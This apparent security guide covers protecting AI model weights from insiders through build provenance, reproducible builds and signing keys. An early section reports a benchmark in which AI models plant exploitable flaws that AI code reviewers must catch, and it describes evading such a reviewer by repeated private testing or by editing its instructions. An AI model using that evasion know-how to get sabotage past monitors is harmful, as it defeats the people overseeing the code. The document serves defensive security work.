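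The monitoring company Datadog uses AI to screen proposed changes for malicious code. It reports that its scanner detected every malicious commit in a set of known attacks on npm, a large collection of JavaScript packages. Some attacks of this kind scramble their code to hide it, which is a warning sign, but a careful insider would write code that looks normal. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, notes that Datadog receives nearly 10,000 proposed changes a week. If a scanner wrongly flagged just 1% of them, staff would also have to investigate about 100 false alarms every week.

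*CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the best test so far of AI reviewers against deliberate sabotage. Six AI models planted exploitable memory flaws in 14 widely used open-source libraries written in C and C++, the languages of most kernels and firmware. Each attacking model also had to write a program that exploited its flaw. Three AI reviewers then examined the code without seeing that program, and had to repair whatever they found. The researchers ran the exploit again, and if it still worked, the reviewer had missed the attack.

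| How the attacker hid the flaw | Attacks | Claude Sonnet 5 missed | Claude Opus 4.8 missed | GPT-6-Sol missed | All three missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In one change, written from a task description | 349 | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% | 0 |
| In one change that imitated the project's real fix | 312 | 13.9% | 13.3% | 5.4% | 11 |
| Within a series of 50 to 199 real changes, usually split across several | 427 | 24.4% | 17.1% | 19.4% | 17 |
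| **Total** | **1,088** | **14.3%** | **10.9%** | **9.2%** | **28** |

Overall, the AI reviewers caught between 85% and 91% of the attacks. They did far better than the developers in the human experiments, although the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. The AI reviewers were looking specifically for memory flaws, could run the code, and didn't get tired.

The reviewers also tended to miss the same attacks. If their misses had been independent, all three would have missed only about 1.6 of the 1,088 attacks (14.3% × 10.9% × 9.2% of the total), but they all missed 28. Part of the gap is because some ways of hiding a flaw are harder for every reviewer to catch, but a separate calculation for each row of the table still predicts only about four. Using models from different companies helps somewhat. Yang and colleagues found that a reviewer from a second company caught about two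 thirds of the attacks that a Claude reviewer had missed.

On the same 143 attacks, Sonnet 5 caught 80% when it saw the full series of changes and 90% when it saw only the edited changes and those that depended on them. This suggests that authors should submit small, self-contained changes, although someone also has to check how they work in combination. Missing tests were another warning sign. When an attacker imitated a real fix but left out its test, the flaw survived about a third of the time against the two Claude reviewers, compared with at most 5% when the attacker kept the whole test. A lab could reject any repair that arrives without a test, though many of the attacks without tests were also incomplete repairs, which are hard to spot anyway.

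GPT-6-Sol missed 100 attacks, but in 79 of them it rejected the change and then repaired the wrong code. A pipeline that blocks rejected changes would have stopped those 79. The two Claude reviewers usually approved the attacks they missed, so blocking would have helped them much less. These catch rates don't measure how many good changes a reviewer would reject. A lab would need to measure that before letting an AI block releases, because engineers who face constant false alarms will press for a way to override them.

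SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so an AI reviewer can't count as the second party, and Anthropic also leaves approval to people. Two-party review exists partly to make an insider recruit another person, who might refuse or report the attempt. An AI reviewer doesn't serve that purpose, even if it finds more flaws than a tired colleague does. If employees can use the same reviewer themselves, an insider can privately test disguised changes until the model approves one, and then submit only that one. Repeated attempts on a human reviewer would attract attention.

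An AI reviewer is therefore more useful as an extra check that can block a change but can't replace a human approval. The lab should run it on every change to the host image, including those that two people have already approved, and hide its exact instructions from most engineers. Edits to those instructions need two-party review too, because anyone who can make them alone could tell the model to ignore a particular directory.

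## Recording how each image was built: SLSA provenance

Reviewers approve source code, but a server runs the image that a build machine makes from it. An insider who swaps the code just before the build, or the image just after it, avoids the review altogether. Build provenance makes many of these swaps visible. It is a signed record of the source, dependencies and build steps that produced a given file, and a lab can refuse to run any image whose record doesn't match its expectations. (SLSA calls such a record an "attestation", but it is not the same as hardware attestation.)

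### What a record contains

SLSA defines a format for recording how a build produced a file. The table shows a shortened record for a kernel image, with invented values.

| Part of the record | Example | What a verifier learns |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | kernel.img, hash 9f3c… | Which file the record describes |
| Build type | Host image build, version 1 | How to interpret the parameters |
| External parameters | Repository lab/host-image, branch main, build file kernel.yaml | What the person who requested the build chose |
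| Resolved dependencies | Source commit 7fd1…, compiler with hash 41be… | Which exact versions the build fetched |
| Builder | lab-build-service | Which platform ran the build |
| Run details | Run 48213, started at 09:14 | Where to find the logs |

The control plane, the part of the build platform that starts each build, should write and sign this record. Administrators run it, and engineers only send it requests. The external parameters need the closest checking because engineers choose them. The list of dependencies is less reliable, since even SLSA's highest build level requires only a best effort to make it complete.

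### How a verifier checks it

A record does nothing until a verifier, usually a program, checks it. The verifier needs the public keys of the builders the lab accepts and the expected values for each image. Suppose Ana, an engineer at the invented lab, copies the official repository, adds kernel code that reads out the weights, and asks the official build service to build her copy. The service does so and signs an accurate record.

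| Check | Expected | Ana's image | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on the record | Valid, from the lab's build service | Valid, from the lab's build service | Pass |
| Hash of the image | Same as in the record | Same as in the record | Pass |
| Builder | lab-build-service | lab-build-service | Pass |
| Source repository | lab/host-image | ana/host-image | **Fail** |
| Branch and build file | main, kernel.yaml | main, kernel.yaml | Pass |

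The verifier rejects the image because of its source, although the signature is valid. If Ana edits the record to name the official repository, the signature no longer matches. If she builds from an unreviewed branch of the official repository, the branch check fails. She could also request an extra compiler option, but SLSA recommends that verifiers reject any parameter they don't recognise.

Keeping build steps and compiler options in the protected branch, where reviewers see them, also simplifies these checks, because the verifier has to compare only a repository, a branch and a file name. A record of every command would be hard to check because the commands change from build to build.

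The expected values need protection too. Anyone who can edit them without anyone else's approval could add ana/host-image to the accepted repositories, so SLSA recommends two-party review for such edits. If the lab verifies images only when they enter its image store, someone with direct access to the store can still replace one afterwards. A second check, just before a server runs the image, would catch the replacement.

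These SLSA comparisons assume an attacker who can request builds and upload images but can't change the official source and has no inside access to trusted systems. Ana fits that description as long as the lab enforces two-party review. A build administrator doesn't, and neither does an author whose harmful change a colleague has approved.

### The four build levels

SLSA grades builds separately from source code. SLSA's *Build* sets out four levels, each of which includes the requirements of the ones below it.

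| Build level | What it requires | Tampering it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | None |
| 1 | A record of the builder, the process and the main inputs, which may be unsigned | None, though it helps catch mistakes such as building the wrong version |
| 2 | A hosted build platform that generates and signs the record | Changes to the image or the record after the build |
| 3 | A platform that also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Interference during the build by people who use the platform |

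Level 2 is partly a deterrent. According to SLSA, an attack on it "may be easy to perform", but an employee who could lose their job may not want to try. The next table gives a rough answer for four kinds of insider, assuming that a verifier checks every image before a server runs it.

| Insider | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who builds on a laptop | No protection | Weak, because the engineer can write a false record | Good, unless the engineer can steal the platform's signing key | Strong, because the key is out of the engineer's reach |
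| Engineer who alters the build steps without review | No protection | Weak, because the engineer can write a false record | Partial, because code inside the build may be able to interfere with other builds or hide the change | Strong, because the record must show every outside parameter |
| Build administrator | No protection | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Author whose harmful change was approved | No protection | The record may identify the commit afterwards | A signed record can help identify the commit afterwards | As at level 2, with a record that is harder to forge |

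According to the specification, level 3 does not protect against "compromise of the build platform itself, such as by a malicious insider". SLSA also lists protection from "insider threats" among the benefits of level 3, but this can only mean insiders who use the platform, not the administrators who run it.

A lab therefore has to decide for itself whether its administrators deserve that trust. SLSA suggests asking how many employees have privileged access, how they could use it to influence a build, and whether a second person must approve its use. Organisations may assess their own platforms, so an auditor should ask these questions even if a lab claims level 3.

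If a harmful change was approved, its provenance record is accurate, because the code did come from the official repository. Investigators can use the record to trace a suspicious image to its commit, author and reviewer, but by then the weights may already have been stolen.

### Isolated, short-lived build machines

Level 3 requires a new build environment for every build. In one of SLSA's examples, an attacker replaces *make*, a common build tool, with a malicious version on a shared machine. The next engineer to build on that machine gets an altered program, even though the source code hasn't changed. If the platform creates a clean machine for each build and destroys it afterwards, the malicious tool is destroyed too. Level 3 also requires that builds running at the same time cannot affect each other.

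The platform also has to protect its cache, where it stores intermediate results for reuse. SLSA describes an attacker who compiles a file with an option that turns off a check on access rights. If the cache identifies the result only by the hash of the source file, a later, legitimate build will reuse the weakened version. The cache should identify each result by all its inputs, including the compiler and its options, and build steps should not be able to write false entries.

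An attack in May 2026 exploited this weakness. SLSA (2026) reconstructed how attackers published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, an open-source project that distributes its code through npm. The attackers first proposed a change to TanStack's code. An automated process ran the proposed code with the project's privileges, and that code planted altered files in a shared cache, which the official release process later loaded. The attackers' code then searched the build machine's memory for the credential that identified the release process and used it to publish the packages.

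Every malicious package had a valid provenance record with the right repository, release process and branch, so the verifier in Ana's example would have accepted them. SANS Internet Storm Center, a security information service, repeated other analysts' claim that the records were level 3, but SLSA replied that npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2. A level 3 platform would have blocked the altered cache. Both runs that published malicious packages had also ended in failure, and SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published by failed runs would have caught the attack within minutes.

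The count of 12 people on the invented lab's build route assumed that ordinary engineers could not interfere with official builds. Many companies automatically build and test a proposed change before anyone approves it. If this lab does so on a platform without isolation, any of its 300 engineers might be able to alter the host image on their own, even if the lab strictly enforces code review.

Level 3 removes that route, but somebody still controls the build process. On GitHub, for example, projects currently reach level 3 by using a shared build process instead of writing their own, so anyone who can edit the shared process needs to be on the auditor's list. Level 3 also doesn't stop a build from sending part of its work to a machine outside the platform, so an auditor should look for such machines.

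### The SolarWinds compromise

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organisations use to manage their computer networks. Attackers probably entered the company's systems in September 2019, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In October they did a trial run, when SolarWinds unknowingly sent customers an update containing test code that the attackers had modified. By February 2020 they were inserting a real backdoor, Krebs on Security (2021) reported.

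*SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, a security company that helped with the investigation, describes the tool the attackers had placed in the build environment. According to SecurityWeek, the tool checked every second whether the machine was compiling Orion. If so, it replaced one source file with a version containing the backdoor, then restored the original after the build finished. It also included safeguards against build failures that might have alerted developers. SolarWinds then signed the result and distributed it as a normal update. The compromise became public only in December 2020.

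Reviewers could have read every line in SolarWinds's repository without finding the backdoor, and customers who checked the signature would have found it valid. A provenance record at SLSA level 1 or 2 would probably have looked normal too, because the build started from the official source on the official platform.

Level 3 is the first level that addresses this kind of tampering. With a fresh machine for every build, the attackers would have had to reinstall their tool each time. SLSA claims only that higher levels would have made it harder for them to persist and to forge the record. If they had controlled the platform, they could have added the tool to the template for every fresh machine, and even a level 3 record would not have shown the swapped file. To detect the swap, someone would have had to rebuild the same source independently and compare the results.

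SolarWinds has since adopted build environments that exist only for a specific task and are automatically destroyed afterward. This makes sense after such an attack, but the people who administer the new system could still do what the attackers did.

### What happened to level 4

The 2021 draft of SLSA had stricter rules for those people. Its *Requirements* describes a single scale of four levels for both source code and builds. Level 4 required two-person review of every source change. It also let administrators override the safeguards only with a second administrator's approval, and required access to the platform to be rare, logged and approved by several people.

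Level 4 builds also had to be hermetic. In a hermetic build, engineers declare every input in advance, each with a reference that can't later point to something else, and the build steps run without network access. This prevents a build script from downloading a tool from a website, where the version might change from one day to the next. The list of inputs is therefore complete, and someone else can repeat the build from it.

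SLSA version 1.0, released in 2023, removed level 4 and all requirements for source code. Two-person review returned in version 1.2 as the top level of the Source track. Hermetic builds have not returned, and SLSA mentions them only as a possible part of a future build level 4. It has also deferred controls on administrators' access to a possible future track on how platforms are run.

So a lab can reach the highest current level in both tracks while each of its 12 build administrators can still alter an image alone. The lab would do better to adopt the draft's rule on second approvals and build its host image without network access. An auditor who reads "SLSA 4" in a supplier's document should ask which version the supplier means, because the old level 4 covered builds and the new one covers only source code.

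SLSA is working on part of the problem. SLSA's *Build Environment track* acknowledges that the existing build levels assume "full trust" in the platform, and proposes three levels of checks on the build machines themselves:

- **Level 1** requires signed provenance for the template from which each build machine starts.
- **Level 2** adds measurements of the machine as it boots. The build platform compares them with known good values before it assigns any work.
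- **Level 3** bases the evidence on hardware. In practice, the build would run inside a TEE, so that administrators of the underlying cloud servers could not read or change its memory.

Level 2 would already help against a build administrator who tampers with the template or logs in to a build machine, provided the template contains no remote-access tools. But the control plane remains trusted even at level 3, because it checks the measurements and supplies the build with its inputs. An administrator who can change the control plane alone could still defeat the scheme. In November 2026, SLSA's *Current activities* still listed the track as a draft that could change significantly.

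### Packages from outside the lab

A host image contains a lot of code that nobody at the lab wrote, and the lab's build levels don't apply to that code. SLSA grades each build separately, so a level 3 image can include a library with no provenance. The tools that produce the image matter as much as the libraries inside it. In SLSA's example, a compromised copy of the file-packing program *tar* adds a backdoor to every program it packs.

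OpenAI had two incidents of this kind in the spring of 2026. On 31 March, attackers compromised Axios, a widely used software library. An automated process that OpenAI used to sign its Mac apps downloaded and ran the malicious version, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026). The process had access to the certificate that marks those apps as genuine. OpenAI concluded that the attackers had probably not obtained the certificate, partly because of the order in which the process's steps ran, but replaced it as a precaution.

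The company traced the incident to two settings. The process referred to an outside component by a floating tag, a label that its publisher can move to new code at any time. It also accepted new packages immediately, with no minimum age.

Six weeks later, malware from the TanStack attack reached two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware stole a limited number of credentials from code repositories those employees could access. OpenAI had started introducing a minimum package age after the Axios incident, but the two devices didn't have the new settings yet. OpenAI found no evidence in either incident that anyone had altered its software or compromised its intellectual property.

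Instead of using a floating tag, an engineer can pin a dependency by naming the hash of one exact version. The build then fails if it receives anything else, so a malicious new release can't enter the image automatically. But someone eventually has to update the pin, and may choose a malicious version. Requiring releases to reach a minimum age before they can be pinned gives other users time to discover the problem first. This also delays urgent security fixes, so the lab needs an exception for them, with a second person's approval.

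Internal copies let a lab apply such rules in one place. Staff or an automated service fetches each package once, checks it and puts it in the lab's own store. Build machines and employees' devices can download packages only from that store, so one device with outdated settings poses less risk. The store also makes it practical to run builds without network access, because the platform can supply every declared package before the build begins. A malicious package in such a build can still alter the image, but it can't send stolen credentials to its author.

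SLSA is drafting a Dependency track along these lines. At its highest level, the platform that imports packages must make the checks impossible to bypass and prevent a hostile package from tampering with the record of those checks. The draft lets each organisation choose its own scans and waiting periods.

These measures mainly protect against outsiders. An insider could publish a package under another name, or find one with a useful flaw, and then propose to pin it. The reviewer might see a one-line change that replaces one hash with another, even though thousands of lines of code have changed. For anything that ends up in the host image, the lab should show reviewers the differences between the old and new package. It should also require two people to add a package to the internal store, because anyone who can single-handedly replace both a package and its expected hash can change the image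 without touching the lab's own code.

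## Rebuilding the image independently to check the builder

Provenance records don't protect the invented lab from its own build administrators. The lab can catch a dishonest administrator by having someone else build the same source and compare the results. But the comparison only works if honest builds of the same source produce identical files, and ordinary builds often don't.

The Reproducible Builds project, a long-running effort by open-source developers, defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate a bit-for-bit identical copy of the output (Levsen 2026, *reproduce.debian.net*). The copy has to be identical because someone who finds that two hashes differ can't tell from the hashes whether the cause is a different build date or a backdoor.

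### Why honest builds differ

The table lists common causes. Several come from the Linux kernel documentation's *Reproducible builds*, which explains how to remove them from a kernel.

| Cause | How it changes the output | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | The kernel includes the time of the build in its version text | Use a fixed time, such as the date of the source commit |
| File order | A packing tool takes files in whatever order the disk lists them | Sort the files before packing them |
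| Build paths | Debugging information contains folder names such as /home/ana/kernel | Build in a fixed folder, or have the compiler replace the path |
| Parallelism | Tasks finish in a different order, or the output includes the number of processor cores | Combine results in a fixed order and leave the core count out |
| User and machine names | The kernel records who built it and where | Set fixed names |
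| Random values | An optional kernel defence shuffles the layout of data in memory | Generate the random seed once and give it to every builder |
| Embedded signatures | Only the holder of the private key can recreate them | Compare unsigned files, then attach the signatures |

In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) searched for some of these causes in about 86,000 unreproducible builds. Dates appeared in 14.8% of them, and dates, system details, build settings and random build identifiers together explained only 19.7%. A lab will therefore probably have to track down many causes one at a time. Diffoscope, a free tool that unpacks two files and shows where they differ, makes this easier.

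### Rebuilding one kernel

Suppose the lab's official build service has produced the kernel image from the earlier provenance example. A second builder, run by different administrators, can check it as follows:

1. The official service publishes the unsigned image, with hash 9f3c…, and its provenance record.
2. The second builder reads the record and fetches source commit 7fd1… and the compiler with hash 41be…. It also uses the same fixed date, folder and settings.
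3. It builds its own image without copying anything from the official one, and signs a report of the resulting hash.
4. If the report also gives 9f3c…, the lab signs the official image and discards the second copy.
5. If the hashes differ, the release stops until somebody has explained the difference.

The attackers who swapped a source file during SolarWinds's builds would have failed at step 5 unless they had also broken into the second builder. The lab has to treat every mismatch as a possible attack, because if staff get used to dismissing mismatches as "probably a timestamp", an insider can rely on them to dismiss one caused by tampering.

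A signature that covers the whole image is easy to handle because the lab can keep it in a separate file. An auditor can then rebuild the image, compare it with the released one and check the signature with the public key.

Kernel modules are parts of the kernel, such as drivers, that it loads when needed. They are harder to reproduce because their signatures often sit inside the image. When a lab turns on automatic module signing, the kernel's build process by default creates a new temporary key each time, so no two builds match. The kernel documentation's remedy is to build the modules unsigned, sign them with a permanent key and save the signatures as separate files, which a second build then attaches. Rebuilders receive the signatures as inputs, so they can reproduce the final image without the private key.

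Weißschuh, a kernel developer, argues in *module: Introduce hash-based integrity checking* (2026) that ignoring the signed parts during the comparison would be error-prone and would force everyone who checks a kernel to use new tools. An insider could also try to hide something in the ignored parts.

*The last step to secure reproducible distribution kernels* (Weißschuh, 2026) describes how Linux distributions handle this problem in different ways. Debian uses a permanent key, which complicates its build process. NixOS turns module signatures off. Arch Linux keeps them and accepts that nobody can reproduce its kernel. For modules built together with the kernel, Weißschuh proposes replacing signatures with hashes stored in the kernel. The build could then produce everything the kernel needs to check those modules, without a secret key.

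### Requiring two of three builders to agree

If two builders must agree, a breakdown of either one stops every release. To avoid this, a lab can use *n* builders and sign an image only if at least *k* of them report the same hash. Rebuilderd is a program that automatically rebuilds packages, and *rebuilderd v0.25.0* (kpcyrd, 2025) describes the same rule for users, who choose three parties and accept a package if two of them confirm it.

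To get a harmful image signed, an insider needs control of *k* builders. To block every release, the insider needs control of *n* − *k* + 1, because fewer than *k* honest builders then remain. With three builders, the choices are:

| Builders that must agree (*k*) | Builders needed to get a harmful image signed | Builders needed to block releases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

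Suppose the invented lab chooses *k* = 2 and divides its 12 build administrators into three groups of four, one for each builder. If one administrator alters an image, the other two builders still agree on the correct hash, and the lab can tell from the mismatch which builder to investigate. An attack by the build route now takes two colluding administrators from different groups instead of one acting alone.

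An attack on the lab by this route now takes two administrators working together, from any of 48 possible pairs, where previously any of 12 administrators could do it alone. If each administrator again has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of turning against the lab, the chance that such an attack could succeed falls from about 1.2% a year to about 0.005%. As before, a recruiter could have a better chance than these figures suggest.

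If the lab also enforces two-party review of source code, the number of employees who could act alone falls from 29 to 17. Those 17 could still use the signing, deployment and key-release routes, so the minimum number of people needed across the whole lab is still one.

The gain also disappears if one person can control two of the builders, for example by administering the cloud account they all run in or maintaining the template they all start from. Changing *k* or adding a builder to the list also needs a second person's approval.

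If each builder signs its own report, the program that counts them needs less trust. *Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) describes such a system for NixOS, in which participants submit signed hashes to a central server that had collected more than 150,000 reports. Someone who took over that server could withhold reports but couldn't forge them without the builders' keys. In the lab, however, the program that counts the reports also decides whether to sign the image, so an insider who controlled it could ignore the reports.

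### When every builder uses the same compiler

The three builders all use the compiler with hash 41be…. If that compiler inserts a backdoor into every kernel it compiles, all three will produce the same harmful image and report the same hash. One person who can replace the compiler in the lab's internal package store can therefore defeat all three builders, which brings the number of colluders needed back to one. If the store requires two people to approve a replacement, the number is two, but the compiler's supplier could still insert a backdoor without help from anyone at the lab.

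The same applies to a base image, the ready-made set of system files to which a builder adds the lab's software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty base image, adding only the libraries the program needs, and auditing those. They also cite a 2016 security talk about a vendor whose website delivered build tools for TEE software over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have altered the tools in transit.

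Reading a compiler's source code may not reveal a backdoor. In a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described a compiler with two hidden functions. When it compiles the login program, it adds a backdoor. When it compiles a new version of itself, it adds both functions to the new compiler, so they persist even after the attacker deletes their code from the source.

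The lab can't solve this by simply giving each builder a different compiler, because different compilers turn the same source into different bytes, so the hashes would never match. David A. Wheeler, a computer scientist, found a way round this, called diverse double-compiling. Suppose the lab suspects compiler A, has A's source code, and also has an unrelated compiler, T:

1. The lab uses T to compile A's source. The result, B, consists of different bytes from A because T produced it, but it should behave as A's source describes.
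2. It uses B to compile A's source again, giving C.
3. It compares C with a copy of A that A compiled from its own source.

If A has no hidden function, the two files should be identical, because A and B follow the same source code and should turn the same input into the same output. If A has a hidden function, the copy it compiles of itself contains that function and C doesn't. The method fails only if T carries a matching backdoor, so T doesn't have to be generally trustworthy. But A has to compile its own source reproducibly, which compilers don't always do. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) found that builds of GCC, a compiler commonly used for the Linux kernel, were consistently unreproducible in NixOS from 2017 to 2021.

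Developers can also start from a seed, a program small enough for a person to check every byte, rather than a large, finished compiler. They use the seed to build a simple assembler, which turns basic instructions into machine code. The assembler builds a better one, and the process continues until it produces a modern compiler. Guix, a Linux distribution, starts from a seed of 357 bytes, and Malka reported in 2025 that NixOS developers were adapting it. With this method, developers don't have to trust one opaque file, but somebody still has to read a long chain of source code. The seed also has to run on an existing processor, and usually on an existing kernel.

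A developer of StageX, a small Linux distribution, wrote in the online discussion *Debian must ship reproducible packages* that StageX builds everything up from source and requires several maintainers to reproduce and sign every release on their own hardware. Another participant replied that this is easier for StageX because it contains far less code than Debian. A host image can also be small, so StageX may be the better model for a lab.

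### How much software is reproducible

Debian, one of the largest Linux distributions, is close to full reproducibility. In May 2026, Levsen reported that independent rebuilds had matched 97.2% of the packages in Debian's next release for standard Intel and AMD machines. Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian had also begun to block new packages that nobody can reproduce and existing ones that stop being reproducible. Maintainers can request exceptions.

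LWN's *Debian to require reproducible builds* notes that these rebuilds take place in a copy of Debian's own build environment. A lab's builders would work the same way. Reproducible Builds reports that 95.4% of packages for the same release were reproducible in a separate test that deliberately varies the conditions.

Malka and colleagues rebuilt 709,816 NixOS packages from snapshots taken between 2017 and 2023. Depending on the snapshot, 69% to 91% were reproducible, with an upward trend. The builds took 14,296 hours in total, or a little over a minute per package, so a lab will probably spend more on finding and fixing the causes of mismatches than on computing time.

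Even a 97.2% reproducibility rate is too low for a complete host image, because one unreproducible package changes the hash of the whole image. If an image contained 100 packages and each had an independent 97.2% chance of being reproducible, the whole image would have only about a 6% chance of being reproducible. A lab should therefore keep its image small and make every package in it reproducible.

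If it makes exceptions instead, it has to compare packages individually, and a build administrator can then hide a change in an exempt package. *repro-threshold 0.1.0*, an experimental tool that enforces a *k*-of-*n* rule on Debian packages, calls its list of exceptions the "blindly trust" set.

Reproducibility can also disappear suddenly. In June 2020, a change to pip, the standard tool for installing Python packages, left only 6% of NixOS's Python packages reproducible. By April 2023 the figure was 98%. A lab that blocks unreproducible images should test new build tools before it needs them for an urgent security fix.

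Old versions can be hard to rebuild. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) describes an attempt to rebuild 18,904 past versions of Android apps that had once been reproducible. Many builds failed, mainly because dependencies had disappeared, though most of the apps that did build still matched. An auditor can check last year's host image only if the lab has kept every input, including the compiler.

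Much less is known about the software that runs AI accelerators. Levsen's figures cover Debian's main collection and a section for proprietary firmware, but not the section with Nvidia's proprietary driver. Nvidia publishes source code for the part of its Linux driver that runs in the kernel, but supplies the accelerator's firmware and much of the other driver software already compiled. A lab can package these compiled files reproducibly, but matching hashes show only that every builder packaged the same files.

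A lab can rebuild PyTorch, one of the most widely used machine-learning libraries, because it is open source. But its usual version for Nvidia accelerators also depends on Nvidia libraries that have no public source code. The 98% figure for Python packages in NixOS is therefore a poor guide to a lab's serving software, which depends heavily on such libraries.

### Three ways to check a finished program

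Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three ways to show that a finished program matches its source code. The methods are meant for an AI company, a cloud provider and a customer who don't trust one another, but they also work between teams in one lab.

The most reliable way to check the builder is a fully reproducible build. One party builds the program and publishes it, and the others rebuild it and compare the results. Building software that runs in a TEE often takes three stages: compiling the program, packing it into a container (a bundle with the files it needs), and packaging or signing the result for the TEE. All three have to be reproducible, because whoever runs an unreproducible stage could add something there without being detected.

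For the few components that the lab can't make reproducible, analysts could examine the finished program with tools such as BinDiff, which compares compiled programs, to check whether it matches the source. But somebody has to decide whether each difference is harmless, and a useful backdoor may need only a few instructions. Doing this carefully for every release would be hard.

The lab can also use a program that an outside project has already built and others have checked by one of these methods. The lab's build administrators then can't alter the program during its build, though they could still replace it when they add it to an image. The lab has to find out who did the checking and how, since Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that such assurances must be legitimate and verifiable. This option works better for a standard component that rarely changes than for serving software that the lab's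 engineers edit every week.

### Would reproducible builds have caught the XZ backdoor?

XZ Utils is a set of open-source compression tools included in most Linux systems. Over about three years, someone using the name Jia Tan gained the trust of its maintainer and the right to change its code, then put a backdoor into two releases in early 2024. On some Linux distributions, the backdoor let the attacker run commands through ssh, a program for logging in to servers remotely. Andres Freund, a software developer at Microsoft, noticed that ssh logins were taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, and traced the delay to XZ. Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that the releases had by then mostly reached only test versions of Linux distributions.

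A server that nobody can log in to shouldn't run ssh, so this particular backdoor would probably have been useless there. But a lab's build machines may well run ssh.

Jia Tan hid most of the backdoor in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The code that activated it was only in the release archives, which are packaged copies of the source. Jia Tan built and signed these archives, and many distributions used them. Release archives often differ from the repository harmlessly, because maintainers add generated files to them. Josefsson's *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* describes checking all those differences by hand as hard and boring.

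An ordinary reproducible build would not have caught the XZ backdoor, because builders starting from the same archive would all have produced the same backdoored library. Malka instead proposes building XZ once from the archive and once from the repository, then comparing the two results.

Malka tested this on the backdoored version in NixOS, and at first the two libraries were identical. The backdoor installed itself only when it detected a build for a Debian or RPM package, and NixOS uses neither format. When Malka set the variable that the backdoor checked, the libraries differed in size, at 258 and 210 kilobytes. So a reproducible build could have exposed the backdoor, but only with an extra comparison and in an environment where the backdoor was active.

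Vincent Bernat argued on a Debian mailing list that building from the repository would not have prevented the attack, because Jia Tan could also have put the activating code there. A reply in *Re: Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024) suggested that it might still have helped, because more developers build and test the repository's version. Both points seem right, since building from the repository forces an attacker to put everything where others might see it but doesn't ensure that anyone notices.

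A lab should therefore build each outside package from an exact commit in its repository whenever it can. If it has to use an archive, it should check that the archive can be reproduced from the repository. Malka notes that the database project PostgreSQL has made this possible for its releases.

None of these comparisons can detect harmful code in the source that everyone agrees to build. If two reviewers approve a disguised change by Ana, all three of the lab's builders will include it and report the same hash. After a theft, the matching hashes would still help investigators, who could largely rule out a lone build administrator and concentrate on the source code, the people who approved it and the tools that all three builders shared.

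## Storing and using the signing keys

When two of its three builders agree on a hash, the invented lab signs the image, and its servers will then accept that image. An insider who can get the signature another way doesn't need to deceive a reviewer or control a builder. They could copy the private key, or they could get the lab's own equipment to sign an image they built themselves. Either could be enough, since stealing the weights takes only one signed image, but a copied key does more lasting damage because the thief can sign any number of images on their own computer without an entry in the lab's logs.

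A hardware security module (HSM) protects a signing key from being copied. It is a tamper-resistant device that uses the key on request without revealing it. The lab generates the key inside the module and marks it as non-exportable. An auditor should also ask about backups, because many modules can send an encrypted copy of a key to another module, and an administrator who controls the encryption could decrypt that copy.

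An HSM does nothing about the second problem. Usually a program logs in to the module, sends it a hash and receives a signature. The module can't distinguish the hash of a backdoored kernel from any other hash, so each of the lab's four signing users can get an image they built themselves signed without seeing the key. The SolarWinds attackers didn't need the company's signing key either, because the company signed their backdoor as part of a normal release.

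### What the signing service should check

A lab can put a signing service between the HSM and everyone who wants a signature. If the service signs whatever it receives, an insider can still get a malicious image signed. Allowing only an automated pipeline to submit images, as AWS does for Nitro, stops people from sending them directly, but the service still needs evidence about each image.

| Check before signing | What it stops |
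|---|---|
| The request comes from the release process, not from a person's account | An employee sending in a home-made image |
| The service computes the hash from the image itself | A requester submitting one file for checking and the hash of another for signing |
| A valid provenance record names the official builder, repository and branch | An image built from an engineer's private copy |
| The source control system confirms that two people approved the commit | Unreviewed code |
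| Two of the three builders report the same hash | A change by a single build administrator |
| The image matches the key's purpose | A debugging version signed for production, or a kernel signed with the serving software's key |

The service should refuse to sign an image if any of this evidence is missing, and should require two people for an emergency override. It should also record every signature in a log that its own administrators can't alter.

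Anyone who can edit these rules or send requests straight to the HSM can still get anything signed. The service's code and settings therefore need two-party review, and the HSM should accept requests only from the service. Some HSMs can also run small programs supplied by their owner, so a lab can put the most important checks inside the device.

If the invented lab does all this and requires two of its four signing staff to approve any change to the service, the signing route would require two colluders. The number of employees who could act alone would fall from 17 to the 13 deployment and key-release staff. A disguised change by Ana that two reviewers have approved would still pass every check in the table.

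### A separate key for each layer

If one key signs everything, replacing it after a theft means changing every server. Labs can avoid this with a hierarchy in which a root key signs only other keys. The details below describe the invented lab.

| Key | What it signs | Where the lab keeps it | Who takes part | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Certificates for the three keys below | Offline HSMs in safes | Three of five key holders | As long as the servers |
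| Firmware | Firmware | An HSM that staff connect only for releases | The signing service and two people | Two years |
| Kernel | Kernels and hypervisors | An HSM behind the signing service | The signing service | One year |
| Serving software | The programs that run the model | An HSM behind the signing service | The signing service | Three months |
| Test keys | Experimental images | Development machines | Any engineer | A few weeks |

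Each server permanently stores the root public key or its hash. A certificate signed with the root key might authorize another key to sign kernels for one year. The server checks the certificate first and then the kernel. If someone steals the kernel key, the root key holders can revoke it and certify a new one without replacing hardware.

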